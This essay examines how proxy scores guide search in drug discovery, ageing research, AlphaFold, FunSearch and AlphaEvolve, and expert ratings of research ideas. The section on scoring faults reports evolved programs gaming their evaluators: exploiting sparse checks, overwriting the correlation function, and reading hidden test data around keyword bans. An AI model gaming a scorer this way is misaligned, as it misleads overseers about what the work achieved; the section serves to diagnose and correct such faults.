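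The correlation r is the predictive validity of the test. Scannell and Bosley use the same normal model, but they set a pass mark and calculate what share of the candidates above it are truly good. They find that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation often matters more than a tenfold change in the number screened. The formula for the best candidate gives a similar result. With a thousand candidates, raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as screening more than twenty times as many. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in the field would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, or as lost in experimental noise.

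Several mediocre tests don't replace one good test. Suppose a candidate is good if its true value is in the top tenth, and passes a test if its score is in the top tenth. With a single test whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true value, 14 candidates must be tested for each good one found. With three successive tests, the number is 70 if all the correlations, including those between the tests, are 0.6.

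A second test can even make the selection worse. Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with benefit to patients, and a new one has a correlation of 0.8 with the first test but only 0.2 with benefit. If the new test were related to benefit only through the first, its correlation with benefit would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The actual correlation is lower, so among candidates with equal scores on the first test, those that score higher on the second are on average worse for patients. A laboratory that validates new tests by checking that they agree with the old one could easily adopt such a test. The ideal second test correlates strongly with benefit and weakly with the first test, which is how the magnetic resonance data helped DENDRAL.

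This arithmetic shows that falling predictive validity could explain Eroom's law, but Scannell and Bosley present this explanation as a hypothesis. It is hard to test because companies rarely measure predictive validity, since that would mean giving patients drugs that had failed earlier tests. Scannell and Bosley criticise the rival explanation, that the easy discoveries have already been made, as circular, because its supporters use the productivity of research to judge how easy the remaining discoveries are. Their own explanation would also be circular without a separate measurement of predictive validity. The evidence for it is strongest in comparisons between diseases, such as bacterial infections and Alzheimer's.

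### When large errors are common

The normal model makes very large errors extremely rare. In practice, a molecule may get an excellent score because it interferes with the instrument, or because the scoring program has a weakness. Programs that search for high computed scores are good at finding these weaknesses. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. If a test score is the sum of a true value that isn't heavy-tailed and an error that is, an extremely high score is probably due mostly to the error.

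Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 in the earlier test with r = 0.6 is an artefact, with an average true value but a higher score than any normal candidate.

| Candidates tested | Chance of no artefact | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0 |

Screening more candidates improves the selected molecule up to about a thousand candidates. Beyond that, more screening makes the selected molecule worse, and at 100,000 it is about as good as one picked at random. If the artefacts were harmful rather than merely useless, the figure for 100,000 would fall below zero.

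*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a more general result about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If they follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation can become negative, and it is then better to stop selecting. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong form of the law, as distinct from the weak form, in which further selection merely wastes effort.

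The best evidence on whether this happens in real drug searches comes from docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket of a protein. The review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that the best docking scores improve with the logarithm of the number of molecules, but artefacts that score well because of flaws in the scoring also become more likely. Larger libraries still seem to help. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search led to molecules that bound more tightly in the laboratory, and some of them activated or blocked the receptor at low doses, while no hits from the smaller search did. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search.

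The protein fragment Aβ42, which clumps together in Alzheimer's disease, is a harder target. *Identification of potent high-affinity secondary nucleation inhibitors of Aβ42 aggregation* reports a search of 539 million molecules in which 54 per cent of those chosen for testing slowed the clumping. An earlier search of 1.9 million had found none that did. This is encouraging because researchers widely accept that artefacts lower the success rate for difficult targets as libraries grow. The two searches may have differed in more than size, and a molecule that slows clumping in a test tube may not help a patient. Still, docking does not yet seem to have reached the point in the table where adding candidates makes the results worse.

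Chemists can also guard against a test's errors by testing many of the top candidates instead of only the winner, and by using a second, different kind of test. If a docking program overrates a molecule, a laboratory instrument probably won't overrate it too. Simon's searcher had the same advantage when his mistakes varied from round to round.

### Drugs that improved the heartbeat

A proxy can fail even when it isn't used to search through thousands of candidates. After a heart attack, many people have premature heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had a plausible explanation, which was that a premature beat can set off a fatal rhythm disturbance. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress premature beats, so they seemed likely to save lives.

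The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, tested this. Its doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already responded well by the proxy. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count, after an average of ten months, of 63 deaths among the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators had stopped both drugs early, and they could not explain the deaths.

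Premature beats did predict death among untreated patients, but a drug company needs to know whether drugs that suppress more of these beats also prevent more deaths. A badly damaged heart may produce premature beats and also be likely to stop. A drug that removes the beats leaves the damage in place and may add a danger of its own, which no amount of data on untreated patients would reveal.

Philosophers of science disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes it as a standard argument for preferring statistical evidence to reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the drug industry's money had distorted the evidence too much for the case to support such a general conclusion. The doctors' mechanism was a world model. As far as anyone knows, it was correct about premature beats, but it left out at least one other way the drugs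 affected the heart. Such an omission is hard to notice until a trial goes wrong, whereas Einstein's mistake about curved space was visible in his equations.

People can also generalize too far from a trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for applying the results of this trial to many heart conditions it did not study.

### Treatments for ageing

The wait for a true score is longest for treatments meant to slow ageing in healthy people. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a tenth. A trial needs about 2,800 deaths to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance. If the participants are around 70 and 2 per cent of them die each year, the trial must follow roughly 30,000 people for five years. If the treatment only works when people start it at 40, the trial may take decades.

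Researchers would therefore like to measure biological age instead. The best-known measures, epigenetic clocks, estimate it from chemical marks on a person's DNA. The early clocks were fitted to calendar age. But a clock that matched calendar age perfectly would be useless, because it would give everyone of the same age the same reading. Later clocks used data on illness and death to capture the differences between people of the same age. In large groups, people whose clocks give an age above their calendar age tend to die sooner.

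This correlation again comes from comparing people. Grey hair also becomes more common with age, but we don't expect dyeing it to lengthen life. To find a clock's predictive validity for treatments, we would need to check whether it correctly ranks a range of treatments whose effects on human lifespan we already know. Few such treatments exist for healthy people. We could start with stored blood from old trials of drugs that reduce deaths, such as drugs for high blood pressure.

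The choice of ageing clock can change what a trial appears to show. In CALERIE, a group of healthy American adults tried to eat a quarter less for two years and achieved about half that reduction. DunedinPACE, a measure of how fast a person is ageing, slowed by 2 or 3 per cent, but two widely used clocks, PhenoAge and GrimAge, showed no significant change. Perhaps DunedinPACE is more sensitive to a short treatment, or perhaps eating less changes something it measures without affecting lifespan. We can't tell which from this trial, because it was far too small and short to measure an effect on deaths.

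Researchers can also test treatments in mice, which live only two or three years, and measure lifespan directly, though the results may not carry over to humans. The transplant drug rapamycin lengthens mice's lives even when treatment starts in middle age. A mouse experiment and a clock have different weaknesses, so a treatment that does well on both deserves more confidence than one that does well on either alone.

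Clocks can reasonably replace the first stage of selection. They could help choose a dose, or pick five treatments out of a hundred for a long trial. The formula shows that even a correlation of 0.4 is useful for that. Clocks cannot yet replace the long trial, because the arrhythmia drugs would have passed an equivalent test.

### AlphaFold and Levinthal's paradox

Learned models have already transformed one search in biology, the search for the shape a protein folds into. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find this shape by trying every possible one. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three local shapes, the chain can take 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes. Trying ten trillion a second would take more than 10^27 years, yet many proteins fold in less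 than a second.

This became known as Levinthal's paradox, and the usual answer is that the chain gets feedback as it folds. Correct local shapes tend to be slightly more stable than wrong ones, so the chain is more likely to keep them, much as Simon's searcher keeps a dial that has clicked. Physical forces provide this feedback in a real molecule, but simulating those forces on a computer is slow.

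AlphaFold, a series of programs from Google DeepMind, learned to predict a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. One of its main clues is how related proteins differ across species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to be matched by a change at the other. A single contact excludes most of the possible shapes at once, like a rule in DENDRAL's Planner.

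Biologists could check the predictions against laboratory results through CASP, a contest held every two years. Teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes how the first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but was not accurate enough to be useful, and how AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy in 2020. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Determining one structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

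Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, attributes AlphaFold's success to a vast search space, a clear, measurable goal and decades of experimental data to learn from. Of these, drug discovery has only the vast search space. A predicted structure helps a chemist design a molecule that fits the protein, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how the two fit together. Neither AlphaFold 3 nor the earlier version predicts whether blocking the protein will help a patient. In terms of the formula, AlphaFold greatly improves an early test but may do little to strengthen the correlation between that test and the final outcome.

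### Ranking the expensive tests

Researchers can also use a model to choose which candidates to put through an expensive test. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) treats innovation as this kind of search. A predictive model ranks the candidate combinations, and the innovator tests them in order. The main quantity is the probability that the next test succeeds, given that all the earlier ones have failed.

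Suppose that exactly one of 100 candidates works. Testing them in random order takes 50.5 tests on average to find it. If a model ranks the candidates and has an 80 per cent chance of placing the working one in the top ten, with each of those ten places equally likely, the average falls to 15.5 tests. The first test has an 8 per cent chance of success. If the first nine fail, the tenth has a 29 per cent chance, because the working candidate must be either in tenth place, which had an 8 per cent chance at the start, or among the 90 below it, which together had 20 per cent. If the tenth also fails, the next test has only about a 1 per cent chance, and the innovator may sensibly give up.

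The model's benefit depends on how many tests the innovator can afford. It raises the chance of success from 10 to 80 per cent with money for ten tests, but only from 2 to 16 per cent with money for two. For drugs, the scarcest tests are clinical trials. Agrawal and his colleagues conclude that much of the potential gain from AI may be lost without heavy investment in testing capacity.

Docking already uses models in this way. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, a classifier learns from a million docked molecules and then picks out the ones worth docking from a library of billions. The classifier is a proxy for docking, which is itself a proxy for true value. Suppose the classifier has a correlation of 0.9 with docking, docking has a correlation of 0.4 with true value, and the errors are unrelated. The classifier's correlation with true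 value is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Using the table's figures, the best of a billion candidates by the classifier has an expected true value of 2.2, against 1.9 for the best of a million by docking. The classifier is therefore worth using, though the improvement is modest for a thousandfold increase in candidates.

Ranking helps only if good candidates are on the list. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, combine a ranking model with a language model that proposes new candidates. The language model is good at writing down plausible molecules, but how plausible it finds one is a poor guide to how well that molecule will perform. So a second model, called a surrogate, learns from the tests done so far. For each proposal it gives a predicted score μ and a measure σ of its own uncertainty. One rule for choosing the next test is to take the highest

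μ + √β × σ,

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. If β is 1, a molecule with a predicted score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3 goes ahead of one with 0.7 and 0.05. If it disappoints, the surrogate lowers its predictions for similar molecules, and the safer candidate moves up. AlphaZero's bonus for moves with few visits has the same purpose. The results also go back to the language model, which can then propose different kinds of molecule.

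After 200 evaluations on an antibody design task, the combined system reached a binding energy 18.2 per cent lower (lower is better) than a language model working alone. On a task with several molecular properties to balance, it beat both the language model and a standard statistical search by more than 60 per cent on a measure of trade-off quality. These computational benchmarks show that the system finds better scores with few tests, but not that those scores matter to patients. The uncertainty σ covers only the surrogate's uncertainty about the benchmark score, so it would not have revealed encainide's harm to patients.

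The uncertainty bonus is also useful for choosing which molecules to put through cheap tests, because testing an uncertain candidate is informative even if the result is bad. But when a company chooses the one molecule to give to patients, uncertainty should count against a candidate.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

Some of these molecules have reached patients. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years. AI systems helped choose the protein it blocks and design the molecule. In 2025, Insilico reported a trial of 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and the trial's main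 purpose was to check safety. Lung volume is also a proxy for patients' health, although a much closer one than binding to a protein. A larger and longer trial would be needed to show whether patients live longer or feel better.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed largely by computation, has gone further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had beaten placebo in two large trials. Doctors already knew from an earlier drug that blocking the same protein helps people with psoriasis, so the main task was to find a better molecule. Clear skin is also close to what patients want, and it shows within months.

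Recursion, a company that uses machine learning to analyse images of cells, tested REC-994 as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early brain scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement, and the company dropped the drug in 2025.

Three drugs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit Scannell's view of where AI helps. He expected AI to be useful for chemistry but to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity, because the data for untreated diseases are poor. He wrote that before the latest models appeared, but his argument would also apply to a better model trained on the same data. In *The predictive validity crisis* (October 2025), Scannell and Singh still named the tests that come before human trials as the core problem. AI could improve those tests too, for instance by matching patients to the biological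 cause of their disease. Scannell thinks companies have less reason to pay for better tests than for new molecules, because they can patent a molecule but competitors can freely use what a better test reveals.

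## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models with an exact score

For some mathematical problems, a computer can score a finished candidate exactly within seconds, whereas a drug company may wait ten years to learn whether a molecule helps patients. As in the travelling salesman problem, the searcher can evaluate any complete candidate but doesn't know which change to try next. FunSearch, a program from Google DeepMind, uses a large language model to make that choice.

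### How FunSearch works

The user supplies a program that scores candidates and a first attempt at a solution, which can be trivial. According to Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. Pick two programs from a store of earlier attempts, favouring high scores and, among programs with equal scores, short ones.
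2. Show both to the language model, the worse one first, and ask for the next version.
3. Run the new program and score its output.
4. Add the program to the store if it finished in time and gave a valid output. Otherwise discard it.

In the first step, the chance of picking a program with score s is roughly proportional to e^(s/T). If T is 1, a program that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. If T is 5, it is only 1.2 times as likely. FunSearch lowers T as the store fills up and then raises it again, so it alternates between developing its best programs and picking weaker ones more often.

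The store is divided into separate "islands" whose programs do not mix. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. The search can therefore get stuck on one island without getting stuck on the others.

The language model was an ordinary code-writing model with no extra training on these problems. The search can work even if most of the model's suggestions are useless, because the scoring program filters them out. The published results took about a million suggestions.

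### A cap set in eight dimensions

A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, counting 3 and 6 as zero. For example, 00, 01 and 02 cannot all belong to the same cap set. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at around 3^1,600, a number with more than 760 digits.

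The language model writes only a function that assigns a priority to each list. A fixed program then builds the cap set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority list that does not complete a forbidden triple. A bad priority function therefore gives a small cap set, but never an invalid one. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept this division of work in a version of FunSearch for mathematicians without special hardware.

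The choice of priority function matters even in three dimensions. If all 27 lists have equal priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it ends up with the eight lists that contain only 0s and 1s. Any list with a 2 in it completes a triple with two of those eight, as 012 does with 010 and 011. Suppose instead that a one-line rule gives a list xyz priority 1 if z equals x² + y², again counting in threes, and priority 0 otherwise. The program then collects 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. These nine lists are the most possible in three dimensions.

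In eight dimensions, giving every list the same priority produces a set of 2^8 = 256 lists. The previous record was 496, and FunSearch found a priority function that gives 512. A computer can check this result by taking each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, working out the one list that would complete a forbidden triple, and confirming that the set does not contain it. The check takes a moment and does not depend on how the set was found. It does not show that 512 is the maximum, and nobody has proved that it is.

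The program's priorities depend on whether the same digit appears at matching positions from the front and the back of a list. The team used this clue to work out an explicit construction by hand.

Reading the code helped even more on a related question, how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. The growth factor per dimension is at most 2.756, and the best lower bound had been 2.2180. A program from FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The team then noticed that this program treated twelve positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the positions within any group left the result unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, a far smaller space, and raised the bound to 2.2202, with this second step accounting for about four fifths of the total improvement.

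The final set has 237,984 lists, yet a few lines of code generate it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think searching among programs works because most problems that interest mathematicians have structured solutions, and a structured solution tends to have a short program. The no free lunch theorem allows this bias towards simplicity to help, but only where good solutions are simple.

### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

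*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The new system edits whole programs of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved a single short function. It also uses stronger language models, so it needs only thousands of suggestions.

AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that is itself a search method. Each new method gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and is scored on the best construction it finds. A call to a language model is slow, but one call can produce a program that tests millions of candidates. Early methods specialise in large improvements to random starting points, and later ones in fine adjustments.

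AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. Other methods also need fewer than 49, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Applied this way to matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, AlphaEvolve's method takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

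The search for such a method uses decimal numbers, and a method correct to ten decimal places is still not exact. The scoring program therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing the method. The rounded method is correct if it satisfies 4,096 equations, which a computer can check without rounding error.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent.

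### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the prominent mathematician Terence Tao, extended this work to 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The paper reports failures as well as successes but gives no overall tally. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

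A hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry that mathematicians try to make small. In a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only around q log q. For q = 10,201, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that the better result was possible, without explaining how, it improved immediately and eventually matched that result. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

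They think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### The successors of 2026

One of the 67 problems has become a standard test. The goal is to choose a probability distribution on an interval of length ½ so that, when two independent draws from it are added, the density of the sum has the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. The table shows the best values since then.

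| Origin | Highest point |
|---|---|
| A formula once conjectured to be optimal | 1.5708 |
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 1.5099 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 1.5053 |
| TTT-Discover, 2026 | 1.50287 |
| CORAL, 2026 | 1.50282 |
| AgentDiscover, October 2026 | 1.50274 |

The last three figures come from *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026). TTT-Discover trains its language model further during the search. CORAL and AgentDiscover let the model decide which earlier attempts to look at and when to change course. Both had web access on this problem, so they may have built on published constructions. The gains have become tiny, while the best proven lower bound is still 1.28. Better examples can only lower the upper bound, so a proof is needed to raise the lower one.

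AgentDiscover's programs would also have won seven past AtCoder contests, in which programmers compete for the highest numerical score. Five contests have a ranking that also counts later submissions, and the programs placed in the top five in all of these and first in two. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between systems mean little.

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, go further and allow the agent to rewrite its own rules for choosing, changing and testing programs, while the official scoring program stays fixed. Organon beat the competing systems on all ten tasks in a set of similar contests, with an average score 20.5 per cent above that of EvoX, another system that adapts its search. (Language models have also settled open problems by writing proofs, as *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*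 (2026) records, but proofs need a different kind of check.)

### Separating the model, the loop and the sampling

A record result could come from a good language model, from the evolutionary loop or from a great many attempts. Several experiments have tried to separate these causes.

The value of a better model depends on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results did not depend much on which model it used. On the density problem above, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much, so the cheap model cost less overall. It beat the earlier record for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs with only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

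The evidence for the loop is mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) removed parts of an open-source system that packs circles into a square. With 26 circles, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one, and with 32 only the full version beat AlphaEvolve. But *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, with equal budgets and over 3.1 million suggestions in all. No procedure was reliably best, and variants of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler ones. It did help to start several procedures, drop those with poor early scores and give their budget to the rest.

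AgentDiscover was not among the 30. On a task of speeding up a program for a simulated processor, it cut the running time to 960 cycles, while the next best system reached 1,098 with the same language model and at least as large a budget. This suggests that how a system uses its model can still matter, though these figures also come from single runs.

Luck accounts for some of the differences. Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs on the eight-dimensional problem found a cap set of size 512. At that rate, ten runs would have about a one in four chance of finding one, so two equally good methods, tried ten times each, could easily look very different. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) finds that a few lucky runs can set the best scores and hide the typical trend, and that on some tasks the leading method changes with the budget.

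Information from outside the search can matter as much as the search's design. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) started with a program that scored 0.791 at predicting properties of molecules. Evolving it using the language model's own knowledge raised the score to 0.797, while evolving it with a literature search raised the score to 0.815.

### Does easy checking make a task easy?

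The AI researcher Jason Wei draws a general lesson in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people can check the results, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
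- the score closely tracks quality;
- the score ranks solutions by degree.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones meets all five conditions. Finding a new diet fails most of them, because anyone can propose a diet in a minute but testing it takes years.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers tend to choose benchmarks that look achievable, so they rarely include tasks that are easy to check and extremely hard to solve. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but no known method finds the factors of a well-chosen number of that size. This example doesn't refute Wei's claim, because the claim covers only "solvable" tasks, but that restriction also makes the claim hard to test.

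A more basic objection is that even a perfect evaluator is useless if none of the proposals is good. A valid cap set contains no forbidden triples, but a random selection of 512 of the 6,561 eight-digit lists contains about 3,400 on average. An evaluator could check a billion such selections and would correctly reject them all.

Wei's fifth condition is part of the answer. AlphaEvolve's matrix program took 15 successive changes. A score that improves along the way, like the clicks of Simon's safe, means the search does not have to guess all 15 at once. A user can sometimes create such feedback. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss, but a score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results. Nobody knows a comparable score for factoring, because a number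 close to a factor is no better than any other wrong answer.

The success of a search also depends on the quality of the proposals. In the normal-distribution model used for drugs, going from a thousand candidates to a million improves the selected candidate by only about 1.6 standard deviations, even with a perfect test. A language model whose suggestions are 1.6 standard deviations better on average gets the same improvement with only a thousand candidates. Checking limits how well a search can use good proposals, but producing them requires some knowledge of the problem.

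### When the exact score is the wrong one

Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in the scoring program, which they called a "cheating phenomenon". Some of these gaps arose because the program tested a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must be positive between 0 and 1 but the program tests it only at multiples of 0.001, the function cos²(1000πx) − 0.01 would pass because it equals 0.99 at every test point, even though it is negative halfway between them.

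Numerical tolerance can cause similar trouble. In the problem with 26 circles, the score is the sum of their radii, and the best values are about 2.636. If the scoring program ignores overlaps of up to a millionth, each radius can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum. *CodeEvolve* lists two results that differ by only 0.00001, so a tolerance of that size could reverse their order. Rounding the matrix coefficients, as AlphaEvolve does, avoids the problem. For circles, one can shrink the radii slightly and then check them with exact arithmetic.

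Farahbakhsh and colleagues found more serious faults in scoring programs that earlier work had used. They describe three kinds.

| Fault | Example | False score | Best honest score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer does not check that the output solves the task | Asked to reorder the rows of a table, a program returned one constant row many times | 0.994 | 0.737 | Compare the output with the original data |
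| The program can interfere with the scorer | A program replaced the function that measures correlation | 200,000,000 | 0.795 | Run the program separately and pass on only its answer |
| The program can see hidden test data | Programs printed the test data, and later ones had the answers written in | 0.201 | 0.153 | Withhold the data and anything the program prints |

In the third case, programs had also read the hidden data directly from a file, and banning certain keywords didn't prevent this because a program can assemble a file's name from pieces. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' findings show that a high score may need a second look, particularly when it is far above the rest. Like an artefact in a drug screen, a program that exploits a fault in the evaluation ranks first as soon as the search finds it, and a longer or better search is more likely to find one. They did not audit every earlier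 system, so their findings do not show that published records were false.

Mathematicians can easily verify constructions like the cap set. The definition is a single sentence, so anyone can write an independent checker and run it on the finished set. For many practical tasks, however, the scoring formula is itself a proxy, and an independent checker would only reproduce it. In one of the tasks that Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected, the goal is to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The formula rewards smoothness, and the true signal scores only 0.727. After the correction, all five systems they compared scored higher, from 0.729 to 0.795. These scores were calculated correctly, but we cannot use them to determine which system came closest to the true signal.

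## Research ideas judged before any experiment

A program can score a cap set in a moment, but most research ideas can't be scored until somebody has done the work. A scientist who commits months to a project has only opinions to judge it by at the start. Two linked studies at Stanford University tested how good such opinions are by comparing experts' ratings of the same ideas before and after other researchers had carried them out.

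### Ratings before and after the work

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing (NLP) researchers to write one idea each. All the ideas were about prompting (how to word instructions to a language model), because such ideas take few resources to test. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote an idea on each person's topic. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

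The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the experts' best, because 37 of the 49 writers had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas.

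The agent searched for ideas by writing 4,000 short proposals on each topic and ranking them, but only about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates. Newer models seem to have a similar problem. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro a list of about 2,500 building blocks from published papers and asked each model 300 times for a novel but feasible combination. Both kept returning to a narrow set of blocks. The range of ideas searched therefore grows much more slowly than the number of requests.

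In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Forty-three people finished a project and wrote a short paper, after an average of 103 hours' work. They tested 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code.

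| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell more than the human ideas' on all four measures, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The AI ideas' ratings also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

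Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The AI ideas that people happened to carry out initially scored 1.2 points higher on effectiveness than the human ones, but in the full sets of 49 the AI ideas scored only 0.4 or 0.5 points higher. If reviewers had overrated some of the chosen ideas by chance, those ideas would probably score lower the second time. This could explain about 0.7 of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls, leaving roughly a point unexplained.

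The reviews suggest that the rest arose partly because reviewers often assumed, before the work was done, that the method would succeed, and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see that it hardly improved on a simple alternative or that it used too much computing. Some AI plans were also impractical. Six called for studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, though leaving out those six does not change the result. Another relied on a dataset that did not exist.

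All the AI ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned prompting, so newer models may do better, and other fields may differ.

### What an expert's rating is worth

The reviewers in the first study hardly agreed on which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked those picks against the other group's scores. The two groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66 per cent of the time at one large AI conference and 72 per cent at another.

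The spread of the scores also suggests that reviewers agreed little. Individual overall scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90, and each idea had about 2.4 reviews. If reviewers' scores for the same idea were unrelated, the ideas' average scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.90/√2.4, or 1.2. The actual figure was 1.16, so there is no sign that reviewers agreed on which human ideas were better. For the agent's top-ranked ideas, the expected figure was 1.1 and the actual figure was 1.34, which suggests a little agreement.

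Language models did no better as judges. The best one agreed with the experts' ranking 53.3 per cent of the time, although the same model could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones with 71 per cent accuracy. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

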